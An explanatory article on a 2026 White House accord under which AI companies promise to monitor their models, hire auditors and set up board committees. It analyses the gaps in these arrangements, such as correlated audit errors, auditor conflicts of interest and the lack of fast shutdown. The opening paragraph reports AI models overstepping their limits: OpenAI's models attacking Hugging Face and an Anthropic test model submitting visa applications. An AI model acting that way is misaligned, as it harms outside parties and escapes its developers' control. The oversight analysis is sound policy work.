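The companies made the encryption discoveries on purpose, but developers also have to deal with things their models do that nobody intended, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes another case, in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. That incident prompted the first action by the White House's new AI task force.

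On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an outside auditor, and to make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

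The companies set dates for these promises on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first committee meetings by the January date. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

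The table shows what different people could do about a developer's mistake under these arrangements.

| | What they can notice | Whom they can tell | Whether they can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Faults during training and use | Managers and the board committee | Only with managers' support |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the company lets it examine | The board committee | No |
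| Board committee | Whatever the team and auditor report | Managers and the rest of the board | Yes, if the company's owners support it |
| NSA | Faults in the unreleased models it examines | Other officials, in secret | The administration can press the company to hold back a model |
| Customers and outside researchers | Faults in released models | Anyone | No, but they can switch to another company |

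An auditor is more useful when it makes different mistakes from the company it audits. Suppose a company's tests miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time, and so do an auditor's. If their errors are independent, both miss the fault only 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time. An auditor who only reads the company's test results would do little better than the company alone.

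The accord could make this problem worse, because the six companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Shared standards make results easier to compare, but every audit would then miss any danger that all six companies overlook. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not prescribe a single testing method, so auditors could design different tests if the companies that hire them are willing to pay for that.

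Auditors would face a conflict of interest like that of the credit rating agencies before 2008, because an AI company that can choose and dismiss its auditor has reason to prefer a lenient one. The accord also does not require auditors to make their warnings public, so a serious one might reach only the board.

The board committee can do more than the auditor, but its independence depends on who elects the board. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta and could replace directors who opposed him. A committee there can still warn him that he has misjudged a risk, but it would find it much harder to stop him from accepting a risk that mostly threatened other people.

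An audit that takes months can show that a company has no alarm for models that contact outside systems, but it is too slow to catch a model while it is doing so. The victims of an attack may be best placed to notice it quickly, so companies such as Hugging Face need to know whom to call, and someone at the developer needs the authority to switch the model off that day.

AI audits could instead resemble the bank stress tests of 2009, with regulators designing the tests and publishing the results. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law could protect auditors who report a danger, delay a release until the company had fixed a serious fault, and have someone other than the company choose the auditor. An official with the power to block releases could block a safe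 and useful model by mistake, so a company should be able to see the evidence against its model and challenge the decision in court.
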